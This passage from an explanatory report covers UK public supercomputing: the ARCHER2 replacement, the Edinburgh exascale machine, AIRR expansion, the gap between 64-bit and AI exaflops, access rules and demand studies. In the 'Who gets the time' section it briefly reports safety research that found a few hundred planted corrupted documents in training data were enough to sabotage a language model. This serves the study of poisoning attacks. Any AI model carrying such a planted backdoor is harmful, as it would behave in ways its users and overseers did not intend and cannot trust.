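The gap after ARCHER2 is weak evidence that the promise has failed. When DSIT made the promise in July 2025, ARCHER2 had 16 months left, too little time to enlarge the building, choose a supplier and install a machine. Earlier delays had made a late replacement almost certain. Ministers and UKRI could still have tried to avoid the gap by keeping ARCHER2 open, but they did not change the closing date.

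Long-term funding decisions since then offer little reassurance. DSIT has given a ten-year budget of at least £287 million to the National Quantum Computing Centre and another to the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, but none to supercomputing. Its top official, Emran Mian, told the Public Accounts Committee that too many such budgets would leave less money for new science. Chapman said he would rather have freedom to move money between years than a ten-year budget. These are fair objections to fixing large sums far in advance, but the government could still set a date by which it will decide on the next replacement.

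That decision will be needed fairly soon. If the new machine opens in early 2028, its five years of funded operation will end in early 2033. The current project will have taken about two years and nine months from the Spending Review to the start of service, even with a site and power supply already in place. At the same pace, ministers would have to commit money to a successor by about spring 2030, when the budget that UKRI received in October 2025 runs out.

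## What the Edinburgh machine adds to UK AI computing

The UK government will spend over £1 billion by 2030 on AIRR, the pool of public computers for AI, and up to £750 million on the new machine in Edinburgh, which is meant to handle both simulation and AI. Ministers often announce the two as one £2 billion programme, so readers can easily mistake the whole sum for AI funding. UKRI has not yet bought the chips for Edinburgh, and the amount of AI computing the machine supplies will depend on which chips UKRI chooses and how it divides the machine's time.

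### AIRR since the AI Opportunities Action Plan

When the AI Opportunities Action Plan came out in January 2025, AIRR consisted of two machines that had not fully opened, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* says the government promised that month to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. Five months earlier, ministers had dropped £500 million for the same purpose. The government made no such promise to Edinburgh. When a peer asked about plans for exascale computing in March 2025, Lord Vallance, the science minister, talked mainly about AIRR. He added that the government "recognises the importance of large-scale scientific computing", according to Parallel Parliament.

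The June 2025 Spending Review provided money for both. A month later DSIT set a target of expanding AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaflops by 2030, and expected annual spending on it to pass £300 million in 2029. AIRR opened fully on the same day, with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs in Isambard-AI and 1,024 Intel GPUs in Dawn. Narayan's written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the same GPU counts for April 2026, so AIRR did not grow in its first nine months.

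The first expansion was in Cambridge. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* announced £36 million in January 2026 for new AMD GPUs, and the resulting machine, Zenith, launched in June. The sixfold increase moved AIRR only slightly towards its twentyfold target because Dawn, the existing Cambridge machine, was small. An unsigned website, *UK public-sector AI compute*, rates Isambard-AI at 21 AI exaflops and Dawn at 1. If those ratings are right, Zenith added five or six AI exaflops, and AIRR now has 6% to 7% of its 2030 target.

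Much of the rest is supposed to come from a £750 million machine that the government announced in June 2026. This money is separate from the £750 million for Edinburgh, as Hazell (2026) points out in *UK Sovereign AI*. The new AIRR machine will combine established hardware with chips designed for inference, or running trained AI models. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) allots £400 million to the specialised chips and leaves £350 million for everything else, including the data centre. DSIT wants a first phase, using up to 10 megawatts, in early 2028 and the full machine, using 20 to 30 megawatts, in the financial year 2029–30.

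DSIT asked possible hosts to reply by 10 August 2026 and had not named one by early December. EPCC has the experience DSIT is looking for, but the national supercomputer will take up the 30 megawatts at its site, so hosting both would need a second supply of about the same size. The proposed machine is also less certain than its budget suggests, because the search for a host does not commit DSIT to any funding, and the government that set out the project in the *UK AI Hardware Plan*, Keir Starmer's, has since ended. Edinburgh's first exascale project had reached about the same stage in 2023, before it was cancelled.

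### Why one exaflop and 420 are not comparable

Edinburgh's promised one exaflop and AIRR's 420 exaflops are apparently measured differently, the first in 64-bit arithmetic and the second in the much shorter numbers that AI tolerates. The two measures give very different figures for Isambard-AI.

Nvidia's specifications give each of Isambard-AI's GPUs a peak of just under 4 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, where a number has only about one significant digit. The machine's 5,448 GPUs therefore have a combined peak of 21.6 exaflops, which matches the figure DSIT used for AIRR at its launch. This count is generous because Nvidia's peak includes a doubling that applies only when half the numbers in a model are zeros, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Without the doubling, Isambard-AI would have about 11 AI exaflops.

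In 64-bit arithmetic the same GPU has a peak of 67 teraflops, which gives Isambard-AI as a whole a peak of 0.37 exaflops. It reached about 0.22 exaflops on TOP500's equation-solving test, roughly a hundredth of the 21 exaflops it has by the other measure.

Publicity can obscure the difference between AI and 64-bit performance. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* repeats a popular comparison that all 8 billion people on Earth, each doing one calculation a second, would need 80 years to match one second of the machine's work. They would need about ten months to match one second of its 64-bit arithmetic. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* reported AIRR's target as "420 Exaflops", without the word "AI".

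When a performance figure is given without its precision, the machine's power consumption can show that the figure refers to low-precision AI arithmetic. Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer* lists a £45 million machine called Sunrise at 6.74 exaflops and 1.4 megawatts. Edinburgh's planners allow 24 megawatts for one exaflop. If both figures referred to 64-bit arithmetic, Sunrise would have to be more than 100 times as efficient as the Edinburgh machine.

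| | 64-bit exaflops | AI exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER2 | 0.02 (measured) | No rating |
| Isambard-AI | About 0.22 (measured) | About 21 |
| AIRR in 2030 | No target | 420 |
| Edinburgh machine | At least 1 (planned) | Roughly 30 to 100 (estimate) |

The estimate for Edinburgh is rough because, as EPCC notes, full details will be known only after the procurement. If each of the 8,000 to 12,000 GPUs in Parsons's estimate were only as fast at AI as those in Isambard-AI, the machine would reach 32 to 47 AI exaflops. If it instead matched Isambard-AI's 100-to-1 ratio of AI to 64-bit performance, it would reach about 100 AI exaflops. The result could fall outside this range because chip makers divide chip space between AI and 64-bit arithmetic in very different ways. Some recent AI chips are slower at 64-bit work than the ones they replaced. Many can also use 4-bit numbers, which would raise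 the AI rating further without speeding up simulations.

On a common measure, AIRR's 2030 target is about 4 to 13 times the Edinburgh machine's capacity, not 420 times. The Edinburgh machine might have more AI capacity than all of AIRR has today if it ran only AI work, which nobody plans. If it spent a quarter of its time on AI, it would contribute the equivalent of 8 to 25 AI exaflops.

### Simulation or AI

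Parsons argues that AI cannot replace simulation, because AI models of the physical world need new, physically correct data, much of which has to come from simulation. One example is IceNet, which forecasts Arctic sea ice. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith* lists it among the machine's uses. Its developers trained it on climate simulations as well as satellite observations, because the satellite record covers only a few decades. A model trained this way can make forecasts with far less computing than a full simulation. It is less dependable in conditions unlike those in its training data, so researchers need further simulations to cover or check those conditions.

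The argument is strong where scientists know the equations but lack observations, but it has little bearing on much of what AIRR does. Projects on Isambard-AI include a language model for Welsh and other British languages, cancer screening from MRI scans and research into Alzheimer's disease with NHS blood test data. None of these needs data from fluid dynamics simulations. Even in drug discovery, the government is spending £8 million on OpenBind, a dataset of how proteins bind to potential drugs, led by Diamond Light Source, which takes its measurements with X-rays. Parsons therefore has a good case for a simulation machine alongside AIRR, but his argument doesn't show how to divide the money between them.

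Ministers have described the Edinburgh machine both as an AI supercomputer and as a machine for modelling and simulation. When a peer asked in June 2025 about the "planned AI supercomputer" there, Vallance's written answer *University of Edinburgh* (2025) said that exascale computing "is not necessarily for AI and has many other uses", but also that the spending would make the UK a leader in AI. Two weeks later, DSIT's roadmap described a machine for both simulation and AI. By June 2026 the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* was describing it as "dedicated capability for high-precision modelling and simulation".

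The planned hardware fits Vallance's answer. GPUs can do either kind of work, so using them does not make the machine an AI computer. The 64-bit target is stronger evidence of its purpose, because AI training leaves most of a chip's 64-bit circuits idle. A buyer who mainly wanted AI capacity would choose chips with fewer of these circuits and get more AI exaflops for the same money. The anonymous official who thought in 2024 that the project made "little strategic sense" was right that its purpose differs from an AI computer's, but that counts against the machine only if AI is the sole priority.

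The government has nevertheless included Edinburgh in its case for sovereign AI, meaning AI that the UK can develop and run without depending on foreign suppliers. In January 2026, it counted the machine as part of more than £2 billion "backing British AI". Well over a third of that money is for the Edinburgh machine, which is meant first of all to replace ARCHER2.

Hazell, who works at the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, gives an example of the risk that ministers have in mind. He writes that in June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for all customers, days after launching them, because a US government order had banned foreign nationals from using them. British firms that had begun building on one of the models lost access overnight.

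A computer in Edinburgh would give some protection against this, since researchers could train models on it or adapt existing ones. It would be a poor substitute for a commercial AI service, which has to answer requests within seconds at any hour, because a research supercomputer normally runs jobs from a queue. Bristol is preparing an inference service on Isambard-AI, and DSIT has given the new AIRR machine the same role. Owning the Edinburgh computer would not end the UK's dependence on foreign suppliers either, because the leading makers of large GPUs are American. DSIT hopes to use British-designed chips in the AIRR machine but has not announced this aim for Edinburgh.

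### Who gets the time

The two programmes differ most clearly in their access rules. DSIT decides who can use AIRR and favours projects with AI "at their core". It has promised dedicated time to two government bodies, which can share it out as they choose. The AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and the Sovereign AI Unit invests in British AI companies. In June 2026 the government said it was doubling the AIRR time available to those companies.

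The AI Security Institute already uses Isambard-AI. In one project with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers tested how easily someone could sabotage a language model by planting corrupted documents in its training data, and found that a few hundred were enough, far fewer than they had expected. Another project examined how descriptions of AI in training data affect a model's behaviour.

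Other AIRR users apply through open calls. Newcomers can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour), and small companies up to 20,000. A call for larger projects, which closed in January 2026, offered 50,000 to 150,000. The largest award is equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for about 28 hours.

DSIT's promise of dedicated time does not cover the Edinburgh machine. Its roadmap says only that the machine will serve research across the sciences and be open to industry. The University of Edinburgh's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower* says it is expected to concentrate on "very large, complex calculations". The AI Security Institute probably loses little from this, because its work suits AIRR's hardware better. But because no share is reserved for AI, any estimate of how much the machine will add to the national supply of AI computing depends on guessing which applications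 for time will succeed.

EPCC also supports AI independently of the new machine. It runs the UK AI Factory Antenna, a pilot project connected to the AI Factories, European centres that give companies and researchers AI computing and expert help. *UK AI Factory Antenna represented at EuroHPC User Days 2026* (2026), published by EPCC, describes the project's partnership with HammerHAI, a German AI Factory for manufacturing, engineering and research. EPCC's Edinburgh International Data Facility, the regional data service for which Computer Room 4 was originally built, stores large datasets and provides computers to analyse them. Neither adds much to national capacity, but both can help organisations that have data but no experience of supercomputers.

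### The studies of November 2026

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises three studies of public AI computing that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published in November 2026. London Economics, which also assessed ARCHER2, evaluated AIRR's first phase and found that universities were its heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. About two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report estimated that the UK's AI computing investments return £6 for every £1 of public money.

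The evaluation found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period it covered, but that demand was starting to look "constrained by system capacity" as the Sovereign AI companies received their shares. The University of Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI has drawn more demand than it could meet. Both can be true, because each call offers only part of the machine and can be oversubscribed while other parts still have room. Bristol also has an interest in showing strong demand, since it is already planning a successor.

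The third study, by the consultancy Technopolis, estimated total UK demand for AI computing at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, and forecast 1.1 trillion by 2031. The unit is an hour on Nvidia's H100, which is close to the GPU in Isambard-AI. Meeting even the present estimate would take about 4 million H100s running all year, and at 700 watts each the chips alone would draw around 3 gigawatts. DSIT's July 2025 roadmap implies a capacity of about 2 gigawatts for all the UK's data centres, most of them built for general business computing rather than AI. The gap is a reason to treat the forecast cautiously, although British users may rent a lot of their computing abroad and newer chips need less power for the same work.

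Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet around 15% of current demand for advanced computing. The percentage makes more sense as a description of the survey's respondents. It cannot be a share of the 33 to 40 billion hours, because 15% of those hours would require about 600,000 H100s, over 100 times the number of GPUs in Isambard-AI. The survey was an open call, shared by bodies such as the trade association techUK in its *Call for input*, and Technopolis acknowledged that it probably over-represented users of national facilities. Almost half of respondents used local or private clusters, and companies relied heavily on commercial cloud.

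Isambard-AI could supply 48 million GPU-hours a year if it ran without stopping, or between 0.12% and 0.14% of estimated current demand. An Edinburgh machine with 100 AI exaflops could supply about 220 million if it did no simulation, which would be 0.02% of the demand forecast for 2031. AIRR at its full 420 AI exaflops would supply less than 0.1% of that forecast. Public machines matter much more to universities, which get just under a third of their computing from national facilities, according to the survey, though that share may be too high because of who answered it.
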